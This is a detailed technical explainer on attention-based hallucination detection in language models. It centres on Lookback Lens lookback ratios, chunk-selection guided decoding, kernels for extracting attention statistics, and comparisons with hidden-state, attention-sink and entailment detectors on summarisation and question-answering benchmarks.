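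A model's attention may also change as it writes. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) compared the beginning, middle and end of generated summaries. In most of the models tested, though not in Mistral, attention became more concentrated on generated tokens as the output grew. Some of this shift is expected because there are more generated tokens to attend to. The shift lowers the lookback ratio, working against the increase calculated above. The head in the table would have the same ratio after 200 tokens as after 20 only if its context share fell from 60% to 13%.

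The dependence on length is a problem for a detector that uses one cut-off everywhere, because the same ratio can mean different things at the start and end of an answer, or for a short and a long article. A classifier may also learn to rely on position if unsupported statements tend to come late in its training texts.

The ratio's dependence on N and g matters less in chunk selection. All the candidates in a round continue the same prefix, so the third token of one candidate has the same N and g as the third token of any other. Their ratios at that position differ only because of where the heads attend.

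Length still affects the size of those differences. If one candidate raises a head's context share from 60% to 70%, the ratio increases by 0.015 after 20 generated tokens and by 0.087 after 200. The increase also depends on the head's starting share, so the heads' relative influence changes as the answer grows. This can affect which candidate is chosen when some heads' ratios support one candidate and other heads' ratios support another.

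### From ratios to a classifier

With one ratio per head, every token that LLaMA-2-7B generates comes with 1,024 lookback ratios. Chuang and colleagues put them into one vector, v, and average the vectors over all the tokens of a span. A logistic regression then turns the average, v̄, into a probability that the context supports the span:

P(supported) = σ(w · v̄ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

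The classifier has 1,025 learned numbers, one weight per head plus the constant b, while one of FUDGE's LSTM guides has about two million. A weight can be positive or negative, so a high ratio counts as evidence for support in some heads and against it in others. Training used standard software, almost entirely at its default settings, and ran on an ordinary processor.

LLaMA-2-7B-Chat wrote the training texts, which were summaries of 1,000 news articles and answers to 2,655 questions with documents attached. GPT-4o then marked the phrases that the source did not support. Chuang and colleagues decided against using HaluEval, an existing collection in which GPT-3.5 wrote the false answers and people wrote the true ones, because a classifier might learn to tell the two kinds of author apart. They also argued that a model's attention weights mean more for text the model wrote than for text it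 did not write.

They used GPT-4o's markings of unsupported phrases to build labelled examples in two ways. With predefined spans, each marked phrase is a negative example. The positive examples are the text before the first marked phrase, the text after the last one, and entire answers with no marked phrases. Each example is therefore wholly supported or unsupported, but this method requires knowing where the unsupported phrases begin and end, which is unknown while the text is being generated.

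The other way uses a sliding window of eight tokens. The software takes every run of eight consecutive tokens and labels it unsupported if any token is in a marked phrase. A four-token phrase in the middle of an answer produces 11 unsupported windows. Five contain the whole phrase and six contain only part of it. The first and last of these windows each contain one token of the phrase and seven other tokens that may be supported. These labels are harder to learn from, but they match the task during decoding, when the classifier has to score whatever eight tokens the generator has just produced. For guided decoding, Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier only on the news summaries.

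### The timing argument

Like FUDGE's guide, Lookback Lens outputs a probability between 0 and 1, so it might seem possible to put it into FUDGE's formula. But the lookback ratios for a step already exist before there is a candidate to score. They depend on the prefix and nothing else, and so does any score computed from them. If we call that score s(prefix) and multiply it into the next-token distribution, rescaling gives

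P(v | prefix) × s(prefix) / Σ P(u | prefix) × s(prefix) = P(v | prefix)

because s(prefix) is a common factor of every term in the sum, and the probabilities P(u | prefix) add up to 1. The guided distribution is identical to the unguided one.

FUDGE avoids this because Yang and Klein's classifier takes the prefix plus one candidate token as input. Its score is s(prefix + v), which differs from token to token and stays inside the sum. The "Do you" example shows the contrast, with an invented score of 0.30 from an attention-based guide:

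| Next token | Generator's probability | FUDGE's score | Result with FUDGE | Attention score | Result with attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| wanna | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| prefer | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

No other token-level rule solves the problem. Raising the score to a power produces another constant. Adding a multiple of it to every logit has no effect, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. A threshold filter keeps all the tokens or removes them all, and choosing the best of eight sampled tokens ends in an eight-way tie. A better classifier would not help, since even a perfect one would receive the same input for every candidate. The guide in Rohatgi and colleagues' example has the same problem, because its scores are exact but one token late.

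The argument applies equally to hidden states, which the generator also computes before it chooses a token. A score from either signal cannot rank the candidates for the next token, but these signals can still be useful at a single step. The software can stop or intervene in some other way when the score is low, and PPLM showed that a classifier's gradient can change the generator's internal state before the logits are computed.

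### Feeding each candidate through the generator

A candidate token has its own row of attention weights once the generator has processed it. The row computed from the prefix plus "wanna" will generally differ from the row computed from the prefix plus "prefer". The software could run the generator on each candidate, score the new rows, and then choose a token.

Reading the attention for each candidate token would require a separate full pass through the generator. Only the chosen token's pass would be reused, since it also produces the logits for the next step. For a 64-token answer, trying eight candidates per step would take as much generation as repeatedly choosing among eight chunks of eight tokens each. Trying the 200 candidates usual in FUDGE would take 25 times as much.

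The new row is also indirect evidence about the candidate, because it shows where the heads attend when the generator is about to produce the token *after* "wanna". If "wanna" was a mistake, the row may not reflect it.

*OPERA*, a decoding method for models that describe images, illustrates both difficulties. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) noticed that false descriptions often begin soon after a token on which all the following tokens concentrate their attention. This token is frequently a full stop or a quotation mark, with little meaning of its own. OPERA uses a form of beam search and feeds each of the leading candidates forward. For every token in a window of recent text, it multiplies together the scaled-up attention weights the token receives from successive tokens. It then subtracts the largest product from the candidate's logit as a penalty. Because the penalty includes the candidate's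 own row of attention weights, it varies between candidates and does not cancel.

But Huang and colleagues found that the pattern becomes visible only after several more tokens. By then, the model may already have written something false, and the penalty may apply to every candidate. They therefore added a rollback, which returns to an earlier token and picks a different continuation if the largest product keeps falling on that token. The delay shows that one extra row can be too little to judge a token by, though it doesn't show that lookback ratios lag in the same way, because Huang and colleagues used a different signal.

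### What an eight-token chunk adds

Chunks provide more rows without trying each token separately, because the generator has to process most of a chunk anyway to write it. The first row comes from the shared prefix, so it is the same for every candidate. The second depends on the candidate's first token, the third on its first two, and so on. In a chunk of eight tokens, one row is always shared and the other seven can differ. Two candidates that begin with the same three words share more rows.

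The shared row has no influence on the selection. Averaging and the classifier's weighted sum are both linear, so the input to σ is

b + (w · v₁ + w · v₂ + … + w · v₈) / 8

where v₁ to v₈ are the ratio vectors for the eight tokens. The constant b and the term with v₁ are the same for all candidates, and σ preserves order. The winner is therefore the candidate with the largest sum of w · v₂ to w · v₈.

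By the same formula, the eighth and last token of a chunk has no effect on its score, because the first row that token affects belongs to the next chunk. If two candidates share their first seven tokens, ending in "estimated $", and one continues with "100" and the other with "80", Lookback Lens gives them the same score. In the next round, the row that follows the chosen figure is the first row of every new candidate, so it also cancels when they are compared. The classifier can still favour chunks that avoid leading up to a figure, but given the first seven tokens, the eighth is a sample from the generator.

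This applies to one token in 16 with chunks of 16 tokens, one in four with chunks of four, and every token with chunks of one, which is the original limit again. An implementation could close the gap by processing the eighth and last token of each candidate before choosing. With a shared cache, a round of eight candidates takes 57 token passes, one for the end of the prefix and seven for each candidate. Processing the eighth tokens would add only seven passes, since the winner's eighth token has to be processed anyway.

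### The selection rule

Lookback Lens Guided Decoding is chunk selection with this classifier as the guide. In each round, the generator samples eight chunks of eight tokens, at a temperature of 0.9 and with top-p sampling at 0.95. Sampling is essential here, because greedy decoding would produce eight identical chunks. For each chunk C, the software records the lookback ratios at every step, averages them into v̄(C), and selects

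C* = the chunk with the highest σ(w · v̄(C) + b)

The classifier scores a chunk from the attention weights it produces, without using its wording. Two chunks with opposite meanings would get the same score if they produced the same attention weights, and the method relies on this being rare.

### Getting the weights out of fast attention code

Computing a score from the ratios takes about a thousand multiplications, which is negligible compared with sampling eight candidates. Getting the attention weights can be harder, because modern software gains some of its speed by not storing them.

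Basic attention computes a full map, with one weight for every pair of tokens in every head. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, part of the documentation for a widely used model library, identifies this map as the bottleneck in generation. The faster alternatives perform the same calculation in small blocks and make returning the weights optional. The documentation for PyTorch, the underlying framework, advises users of its standard attention module to turn the weights off to get the optimised version.

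Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, put the size of a full map at about a gigabyte for one layer with 32 heads and an input of 4,000 tokens. The size grows with the square of the length, so at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens it is tens of gigabytes per layer. Lookback Lens needs only a tiny part of this. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and an input of 4,096 tokens, the amounts are:

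| What the software keeps | One layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention map | 1.1 GB | 34 GB |
| One row per head | 0.26 MB | 8.4 MB |
| Context share per head | 128 bytes | 4 KB |

The last row is enough because a head's weights sum to 1. Subtracting the context's share from 1 gives the generated text's share, and these two shares, together with the two token counts, determine the lookback ratio.

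In October 2026, Volodichev and colleagues published kernels, programs for the graphics processor, that compute this share in the same pass as attention itself. They build on FlashAttention, a fast method that goes through the earlier tokens in blocks. It cannot apply the softmax directly, because the total to divide by is unknown until the last block. It therefore keeps a running maximum M of the raw scores and a running total T of their exponentials, and rescales T whenever a new block raises the maximum:

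T ← T × e^(M_old − M_new) + Σ e^(score − M_new), summed over the new block

The new kernels keep one more running total, C, which they update the same way but sum only over context tokens. At the end, C / T is the context share.

For example, a head might have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three context tokens, and 3 and 1 for two generated tokens. After the context block, the running maximum M is 2, and the overall total T and context total C are both 1 + 0.368 + 0.135 = 1.503. The next block raises M to 3, so both totals are multiplied by e⁻¹, which gives 0.553. The generated tokens then add 1 + 0.135 to T, bringing it to 1.688, while C stays at 0.553. The context share is 0.553 / 1.688, or 33%, exactly what an ordinary softmax over the five scores would give. This method doesn't need to store individual weights, and it computes C from exponentials that FlashAttention has already computed.

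In tests by Volodichev and colleagues on an H100 graphics card, extracting the statistics behind five published detectors, including Lookback Lens, from every head and layer added 16% to the time of a forward pass through Qwen3-8B at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. Extracting lookback ratios alone should take less time, because two of the five detectors need the total attention each token *receives*, which requires a second pass over the attention scores. In tests of single layers with the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, statistics from the first pass over the scores added 3% to 15% to the time for attention, and statistics from both passes added 16% to 58%.

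The advantage of the new kernels is clearest on a long input. For one example of 7,200 tokens, 785 of them in the answer, the new kernels added 53 milliseconds and 23 megabytes, while a conventional implementation that stored the weights of one layer at a time added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 gigabytes.

### Finished texts and texts in progress

Those timings are for finished texts. Volodichev and colleagues give a model the context and a complete answer, often written by a different model, and process everything in one pass. The timing argument doesn't apply to this task, because every token already has its own row. Their version of the lookback ratio uses the row at each answer token's own position, one step later than the row that produced the token. A detector for finished text can use either row, or any later one. It can flag or reject the answer, but it can't steer the writing because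 the answer is already complete.

During generation, each head produces only one row of attention weights per step, so the software doesn't need a full attention map of the answer. It can process the prompt with the fast kernels because lookback ratios exist only for generated tokens. Memory is therefore a minor concern unless the software also switches to the basic method for the prompt.

The 16% and 1.4% figures do not apply to choosing single tokens, because part of the added time is fixed for each pass, whatever its length. On inputs of 90 to 253 tokens, a pass through Qwen3-8B took 33 milliseconds without the statistics and 108 with them. Most of the added time went to the Python code around the kernels, and the graphics processor was busy for only 5 milliseconds longer. This overhead is a small share of a single pass over a long document, but a generator that incurred it at every token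 would run several times slower. Volodichev and colleagues have not written a version for token-by-token generation. They expect one to be possible, since running totals from separate parts of the text can be merged, and they expect much of the overhead to be avoidable.

*LEMON* measures how much time reading attention adds during generation. Its monitor reads the attention weights at every step, which forces the generator to use the basic attention method. With LLaMA-2-13B, the faster of its two versions added 2.6 milliseconds per step, or 6%, and the other added 8%. The monitoring network accounted for only 0.3 of the 2.6 milliseconds. Most of the rest was spent extracting the weights and updating a graph built from them, and Lookback Lens has no such graph. The timing comes from a single question-answering example, so it doesn't show how much slower the basic method gets as documents grow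 longer. For inputs of ordinary length, it suggests that reading attention adds far less work than generating the seven chunks out of eight that are discarded.

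## What can a classifier learn from attention that it cannot learn from the words?

In principle, a classifier can learn nothing from attention that it could not learn from the text and the generator's parameters, because together these determine the attention weights. For judging whether a source article supports a summary, the text alone is enough, because support depends only on the article and the summary. If S is support, T the full text including the article, and A the attention weights, then T fixes S, so the mutual information I(S; A | T) is zero and a classifier of unlimited ability would gain nothing from A.

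The probability that an unfinished summary will end up supported depends on how the particular generator tends to continue text, so a perfect prediction requires the generator's weights as well as the prefix. Attention still adds no information beyond the weights and the prefix.

Attention can make the task much easier for real classifiers, which are limited. To judge from the words whether the article supports a summary, a classifier has to find the relevant passage and compare its meaning with the summary's. The generator has already processed the article with billions of parameters. If certain heads attend more to the article when the generator writes a supported statement, their lookback ratios directly reflect this, and a classifier with one learned weight per head can detect it.

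In these experiments, GPT-4o marked the unsupported phrases by reading the words, and the attention-based classifiers learned to predict its marks. Chuang and colleagues report that people who checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 70 summaries agreed with 97% of them. A large language model that reads the text can therefore already do this task well, and an attention-based classifier approximates it with less compute.

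### What attention leaves out

The lookback ratio adds up a head's attention over the whole prompt, so it doesn't show where in the article the head attended. The text about Beyoncé gave the yearly earnings of several other singers. A summary that credited her with one of their totals would be unsupported, but the generator would probably have attended closely to the article to copy the number. The summary's lookback ratios could therefore look like those of a correct statement.

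Averaging over a chunk also discards the order of its tokens, and the classifier never receives the words themselves. A classifier that used the full attention map would lose less information, but it would have to learn from a much larger input.

Attention is suited to judging whether the source supports the output, because support is a relation between the two. Rhyme, by contrast, depends on how a word sounds, and formality depends largely on word choice, as in "want to" and "wanna". FUDGE's classifiers receive this information directly. A generator's attention might contain traces of it, but there is no obvious reason to look there.

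Hidden states carry information about the words and their context, and can be useful for classifying other attributes. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained classifiers on hidden states to predict whether generated programs were correct. The best classifier reached an AUROC of 90% on one set of programming problems. Klassert left attention out because its memory use grows with the length of the text, so the thesis does not show which signal is better for code.

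### The 2024 detection tests

Chuang and colleagues compared classifiers based on lookback ratios with classifiers based on hidden states or text. They used news summaries and answers to questions, all generated by LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Each question came with three documents, and the middle one contained the answer. They trained the classifiers on one task, then tested them on held-out examples of that task and on the other task.

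The hidden-state classifiers used the same kind of logistic regression as Lookback Lens, with 4,096 inputs from layer 24, 28 or 32 of the generator. The text-based ones were entailment models, which take two texts and judge whether the first implies the second. Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned one on the same data as Lookback Lens. The company Vectara had trained the other on about 731,000 labelled examples. The table gives AUROC in percent, with ranges across the two tasks and, for hidden states, the three layers:

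| Classifier | Spans, same task | Spans, new task | Windows, same task | Windows, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 89–91 | 82–85 | 85–87 | 66 |
| Hidden states | 83–92 | 79–85 | 95–97 | 56–59 |
| Entailment model, same data | – | 55–71 | – | 53–65 |
| Vectara's entailment model | – | 59–77 | – | 57–62 |

On spans with known boundaries, classifiers using lookback ratios and hidden states transferred about equally well between tasks. Lookback ratios did better when the classifier was trained on questions and tested on summaries, and the hidden states of layer 28 did better in the other direction. Attention had a clear advantage only with sliding windows of eight tokens, the setting that matters for guided decoding.

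A classifier using hidden states did much better than one using lookback ratios on windows from the training task, but little better than guessing on the new task. Hidden states encode topic, vocabulary and much else, so the classifier can learn patterns that hold in one collection but not in another. Lookback ratios contain no vocabulary, so there are fewer such patterns to learn. Adding more hidden states did not help, since a classifier that combined four layers, with 16,384 inputs, still had an AUROC of only 59% on the new task.

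The 95–97% for hidden states is suspiciously high. Windows that mix supported and unsupported words should be harder to classify than clean spans, but the hidden-state classifier scored higher on them. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so if windows from the same answer ended up in both the training and test halves, the classifier could have scored well by recognising answers from its training data. That would exaggerate the drop on the new task.

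The entailment models were also at a disadvantage, because eight tokens are often a fragment of a sentence. Vectara's model reached 77% on spans from summaries but 57% on eight-token windows. So the test shows that lookback ratios work better than these models on short fragments, but it is weaker evidence of how well a model that reads the text could do with whole sentences.

An AUROC of 66% is a modest result. Suppose a round of chunk selection has eight candidates, four supported and four not, and the classifier's scores for each group follow normal distributions with equal spread. With an AUROC of 66%, the highest-scoring candidate would be supported just over 70% of the time. With an AUROC of 58%, which is typical of classifiers that use hidden states, it would be supported about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice.

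This calculation assumes that the classifier ranks candidates for one prefix as well as it ranks windows from different answers. The detection tests did not check this.

### Which heads carry the signal?

To find out whether a few heads do most of the work, Chuang and colleagues kept only those with the largest weights in the trained classifier and trained a new classifier on them. They also tried the heads with the most positive or most negative weights. These tests used spans, and the table again gives AUROC on the new task:

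| Heads used | Questions to summaries | Summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| 10 largest weights | 71.2 | 79.2 |
| 100 largest weights | 82.8 | 81.1 |
| 100 most positive | 75.4 | 74.4 |
| 100 most negative | 74.4 | 73.0 |

No small set of attention heads matched the full classifier both when moved from summaries to questions and when moved from questions to summaries. Ten heads, about 1% of the total, came within three points of it in the first direction, and a hundred came within three points in both. The signal is spread across many heads, with a good deal of repetition between them.

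Layers show a similar pattern. Classifiers that used attention from only four adjacent layers did best with layers 13–16 or 17–20, scoring about 81% on summaries and 78% on questions. Those that used the first four layers scored 70% and 64%, and those that used the last four scored 66% and 71%.

When a head with a negative weight attends more to the generator's own output, the classifier counts this as evidence of support. Chuang and colleagues suggest that positive heads ground the text in the source, while negative heads keep it consistent with what the generator has already written. For example, a summary that names a singer in one sentence needs to refer back to that name in the next. Classifiers that used only positive or only negative heads performed worse than one that used the same number of heads with the largest weights, regardless of sign.

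That explanation is still a conjecture. In a regression with many correlated inputs, a negative weight on one head can offset an overly large positive weight on another. *AggTruth* (June 2025) reports strong correlations among heads and also examined each head separately. In most of its combinations of model and dataset, most heads gave the source passage more attention during supported text than during unsupported text, and in some, nearly all heads did. It measured the share of attention on the passage, which is not the same as the lookback ratio, but the result suggests that only a minority of heads may attend more to the model's own output during supported text.

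Position in the answer could also explain part of that pattern, because the passage's share of attention tends to fall as the answer gets longer, and unsupported statements may come late. *AggTruth* therefore also gives its classifier the passage's share of all tokens so far.

### A retest on other data

*AggTruth* also tested how well Lookback Lens works outside the original experiment. The simplest feature in *AggTruth* is the sum of each head's attention weights on the source passage, excluding the instructions and the question. For each token, *AggTruth* uses the row of attention weights computed after the generator has processed that token, while Lookback Lens uses the row used to generate it.

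The test data came from two question-answering collections, Natural Questions and HotPotQA, and two collections of news summaries, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. GPT-4o labelled the output, and the classifiers scored windows of eight tokens. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat when the classifiers had trained on CNN/Daily Mail summaries:

| Classifier | XSum | HotPotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
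| Lookback Lens, original classifier | 72.2 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| Lookback Lens, retrained | 70.0 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 70.0 | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| *AggTruth* sum | 70.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |

Lookback Lens barely beat guessing when transferred from summaries to questions, although Chuang and colleagues had measured 66% for the same kind of transfer. Hidden states did much better, reversing the 2024 ranking. When transferred from Natural Questions to summaries, the retrained Lookback Lens scored 64% on XSum and 68% on CNN/Daily Mail, while hidden states scored about 63% on both.

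The two studies used different prompts and sampled different examples, and their error rates differed. GPT-4o passed 74.4% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries in the retest, compared with 49.6% in 2024, though the generator was the same. The prompt change may matter especially because Lookback Lens counts the instructions as context.

The XSum column is the most relevant to guided decoding of summaries, because Chuang and colleagues also trained their guide on CNN/Daily Mail and used it on XSum. All four classifiers scored within about two points of each other on XSum. The hidden-state classifier had scored 98% on held-out windows from CNN/Daily Mail, so most of its drop came from switching to a different news collection, while the task was still summarization.

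Attention sums seem to have a reliable advantage over Lookback Lens when the classifier is trained on summaries and tested on questions, since the advantage is about the same whether the classifier uses all attention heads or a selection. When it is trained on questions and tested on summaries, the advantage depends on the selection. The sum scored 67.0% on XSum with the heads used in *AggTruth*'s main results, about half the total, but 58.2% with all heads, which is below the retrained Lookback Lens. The higher figure is too optimistic because *AggTruth* picked the selection method by its performance on the test sets.

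The other three generators, from Meta, Microsoft and Google, gave mixed results. For Llama-3.1-8B, with training on summaries, hidden states scored 86.0% on HotPotQA against 76.6% for *AggTruth*'s best method, but *AggTruth* led on Natural Questions by 85.3% to 76.8%. For Gemma-2-9B, hidden states from the last layer scored 31.6% on HotPotQA, which is so far below 50% that the classifier had learned a pattern that was reversed in the new data. *AggTruth* did not test Lookback Lens on these models, so the retest does not show how well Lookback Lens works on newer generators.

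### Attention sinks

A possible weakness of the lookback ratio is that much of the attention on the prompt may have nothing to do with its content. Transformers often place large attention weights on a few tokens, called attention sinks, regardless of their meaning. The sink is typically the first token of the input. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so when it has little to retrieve from other tokens, it seems to place the remaining weight on the sinks.

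A head that puts 70% of its attention on the first token and 10% on the article has the same lookback ratio as one that puts 80% on the article. The *AggTruth* sum distinguishes the two heads because it counts only attention on the article, which may be one reason it transferred better.

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector from the sinks themselves. For each head, SinkProbe computes the average attention that every token receives from later tokens:

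sink score of token i = (sum of the weights on token i from later positions) / (number of later positions)

The method keeps the few largest attention scores from each head, without recording which tokens they belong to, and passes them to a logistic regression. The largest score almost always belongs to a token in the prompt. The lower a score ranks, the more often it belongs to a token in the answer, where it indicates that the generator keeps attending to something it has just written.

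Their paper prints the lookback ratio with attention to the answer in the numerator, the reverse of the 2024 definition. It associates a high ratio with hallucination, which therefore agrees with Chuang and colleagues, who associate hallucination with a low one. The reversal makes no real difference to a trained classifier, because its weights can take the opposite signs.

Binkowski and colleagues tested seven detectors on four generators and seven datasets. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations, but Lookback Lens was usually less than two points behind. On SQuADv2, a set of reading-comprehension questions, Lookback Lens scored 77–78% and SinkProbe 76–80%. These scores come from cross-validation within each dataset, so they do not measure how well either method transfers to other datasets.

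Many of these datasets have no source document, and any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Lookback Lens still reached 82–84% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Each prompt there contains a problem to solve, so the ratios must reflect something broader than failure to use a source. One possibility is solution length, which affects the ratios and may be greater when the model gets a problem wrong.

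A large attention weight does not always mean a large influence. A token with 70% of a head's attention contributes little to the head's output if its value vector is close to zero, as is common for attention sinks. Binkowski and colleagues found that their classifier relied mostly on sinks with unusually large value vectors. They describe the evidence as correlational and propose changing the sinks directly to test whether this reduces hallucinations.

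### Moving a detector to another generator

Chuang and colleagues tried to reuse their classifier on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600 heads, although the classifier had weights for only 1,024. They ran both models on the same answers, all written by the 7B model, and fitted a linear regression to predict each of the 7B model's ratios from all 1,600 of the 13B model's ratios. They then fed the predicted ratios to the existing classifier.

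| Test on the 13B model | Spans, trained on 13B | Spans, moved from 7B | Windows, trained on 13B | Windows, moved from 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to summaries | 84.0 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 58.8 |
| Summaries to questions | 84.3 | 78.2 | 60.8 | 60.5 |
| Questions to other questions | 93.3 | 80.6 | 63.7 | 62.4 |

Transferring the classifier between models lowered its score by 6 to 13 points on spans. The drop was less than two points on windows, but the 13B model's own classifier already scored low there, so the score had little room to fall. The transfer needed no new labels, but both models had to process the same texts so that the regression could match their heads. The two models belong to the same family, which probably made matching easier.

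If two models are unrelated, heads in the same position don't correspond to each other. *LEMON* (October 2026) shows this with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. When describing a restaurant that was closed on Mondays, both models wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. At the word "Sunday", the lookback ratios of heads in the same positions had a correlation of 0.04. Across 104 words that both models hallucinated, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

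A layer combines the outputs of its heads with a matrix that has one block for each head. Swapping two heads along with their blocks leaves the layer's output unchanged, so nothing in training favors putting a particular function in head 13 rather than head 14. Two models could therefore have similar heads in different positions and still show low correlations.

*LEMON*'s detector is a network whose score does not depend on the order of the attention heads within a layer. It treats the text as a graph whose nodes are groups of eight tokens, connected by attention weights. It also uses the probability that the generator assigned to each token it generated.

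The main test used six generators from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen family. The detector trained on five of them and then scored the sixth without any labelled examples from it. The task was to find unsupported tokens in answers, summaries and descriptions of businesses:

| Detector | Average AUROC on an unseen generator |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 51.4 |
| Lookback ratios, heads in original order | 51.5 |
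| Lookback ratios, heads matched first | 57.1 |
| Token probabilities | 59.8 |
| *LEMON*, but sensitive to head order | 58.7 |
| *LEMON*, token probabilities only | 64.5 |
| *LEMON*, attention only | 64.6–65.6 |
| *LEMON*, both | 67.8–69.4 |

The ranges cover two versions of the network. Ignoring head order clearly helps, since the version sensitive to it scored about ten points lower. The network did almost as well with token probabilities alone as with attention alone, so the full result does not measure attention's contribution. Adding attention to the probabilities gained only three to five points.

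The hidden-state result is also unsurprising, because each dimension of a hidden state has a different meaning in each model and this baseline made no attempt to match them. The result shows that a simple classifier trained on hidden states cannot transfer between unrelated models, but hidden states may still contain a signal that can.

Labelling about a thousand outputs from the new generator and training a fresh Lookback Lens for guided decoding is fairly cheap. Chuang and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 CNN/Daily Mail summaries at about $12. A detector like *LEMON* would avoid the labelling and retraining, but its AUROC is below 70%.

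### Does it have to be the generator's own attention?

Chuang and colleagues assumed that a generator's attention is more informative for text it wrote itself, but they did not test this. Judging by the 13B results, it may not matter much who wrote the text. They extracted the 13B model's ratios while it processed the 7B model's answers. If the detection tests used the same texts, the 13B model's classifier scored about as well on spans of the 7B model's writing (84%) as the 7B model's own classifier did (82–85%). It did worse on windows, at 60–61% compared with 66%.

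The information argument gives no reason to use only the generator's attention. If support is a relation between two texts, any model that processes both might produce useful attention. Volodichev and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They gave four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a context, a question and an answer written by another model or a person. They then used logistic regressions to predict whether the context supported the answer, based on the Qwen3 model's hidden states, its attention, the probabilities it assigned to the answer's tokens, or some combination of these.

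Adding attention features significantly raised the F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, in six of 12 comparisons (three benchmarks with four readers each) and never significantly lowered it. In four of the six, attention significantly improved a classifier that already had hidden states. In the other two, the gain was significant only over the token probabilities.

Attention features raised F1 most where the baseline was weak. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, adding seven attention features to token probabilities raised the 8B reader's F1 from 0.43 to 0.55. On HaluBench, a mixed collection, a larger set of features based on attention sinks raised the same reader's F1 from 0.74 with hidden states alone to 0.79.

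The lookback ratio did not contribute to these gains. It was a candidate for the seven features, but the selection procedure dropped it and kept measures of how concentrated each head's attention was. This is weak evidence against the ratio because the selection used only one benchmark and one reader. It also averaged the ratio over a group of heads, whereas Lookback Lens gives each head its own weight.

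Volodichev and colleagues also prompted nine language models of 4 to 9 billion parameters to judge the answers from their text. The best judge scored 0.62 on RAGTruth, 0.76 on HaluBench and 0.66 on the third benchmark, TRIVIA+, slightly below the 0.64, 0.79 and 0.67 of the best classifiers using a language model's internal signals. The classifiers had trained on thousands of labelled answers from the same benchmarks, while the judges saw at most eight examples in their prompts. These small margins are consistent with the view that internal signals mainly reduce the computation needed to judge an answer.

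The study also shows that a classifier can score well on a benchmark without seeing any context. On the original HaluBench, a simple classifier that used only the words of the answer, weighted by how distinctive they were, reached an AUROC of 84%. Most of that collection comes from HaluEval, where correct answers tend to be short names and false ones long sentences. On the HaluEval part, counting the words in each answer was enough to reach 97%. Chuang and colleagues had avoided HaluEval because they feared a similar shortcut.

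After Volodichev and colleagues balanced the lengths, the answer-only classifier fell to 66%. The seven attention features alone scored 63–66% on the filtered data, no better than the answer-only classifier. The sink features reached 80–88%, so they must have captured something beyond wording and length. On RAGTruth, where real models generated the answers, the answer-only classifier still reached 73%, compared with 84–86% for the seven features.

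The 2024 tests did not include this kind of comparison. Eight-token windows remove differences in length but not in position, and the lookback ratio partly reflects position. A classifier given only each window's position in the answer would have been a useful check on the 66%.

### Access to the model

Commercial services generally don't return attention weights, so a developer who wants to use Lookback Lens has to run an open-weight generator. If that generator uses sliding-window attention, some of its layers can attend only to the most recent few thousand tokens, which may exclude part of a long article. *AggTruth* limited its inputs to 4,096 tokens for this reason.

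With a separate reader, the developer needs access to the reader's internals but not the generator's. For guided decoding, a service would still have to let the developer sample several continuations of a given prefix. The reader would also have to process the article once and each candidate chunk as it arrived, whereas Lookback Lens uses attention the generator has already computed. But the reader's input would include each chunk's last token, which Lookback Lens cannot score. Volodichev and colleagues tested their readers only on finished answers, so it is unknown how well one would choose between chunks.

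## Does choosing chunks by attention make summaries and answers more faithful?

In the main tests, choosing chunks by attention made news summaries more faithful. The share of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's summaries that passed GPT-4o's check for faithfulness rose from 49.0% with greedy decoding to 58.6% with Lookback Lens Guided Decoding. The gain in question answering was smaller and may have had little to do with attention. Guiding decoding with a classifier that used only text worked as well on both tasks.

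### The 2024 experiments

Chuang and colleagues tested their guide, trained only on summaries from CNN/Daily Mail, on three other sets of prompts:

- **XSum:** The generator summarised 1,000 BBC articles, and GPT-4o judged whether the article supported everything in each summary.
- **Natural Questions:** The generator answered the 2,655 questions from the detection tests. An answer counted as correct if it contained one of the accepted answers word for word.
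- **MT-Bench:** The generator wrote the second reply in 80 conversations, after a first reply by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 rated the quality of the second reply from 1 to 10. For 50 conversations that did not involve mathematics, GPT-4o also rated how faithful the reply was to the conversation so far.

Every guide chose among eight chunks of eight tokens:

| Guide | XSum | Natural Questions | MT-Bench, faithfulness | MT-Bench, quality |
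|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 49.0% | 71.2% | 6.08 | 5.10 |
| Lookback ratios | 58.6% | 74.2% | 6.27 | 5.10 |
| Vectara's entailment model | 59.0% | 74.2% | 6.12 | 5.03 |
| Entailment model, same data as Lookback Lens | 44.1% | 72.5% | 5.72 | 4.99 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 47.5% | 73.9% | 5.65 | 5.16 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 48.9% | 73.0% | 5.71 | 5.06 |
| Hidden states, layer 32 | 48.3% | 73.9% | 5.49 | 4.91 |

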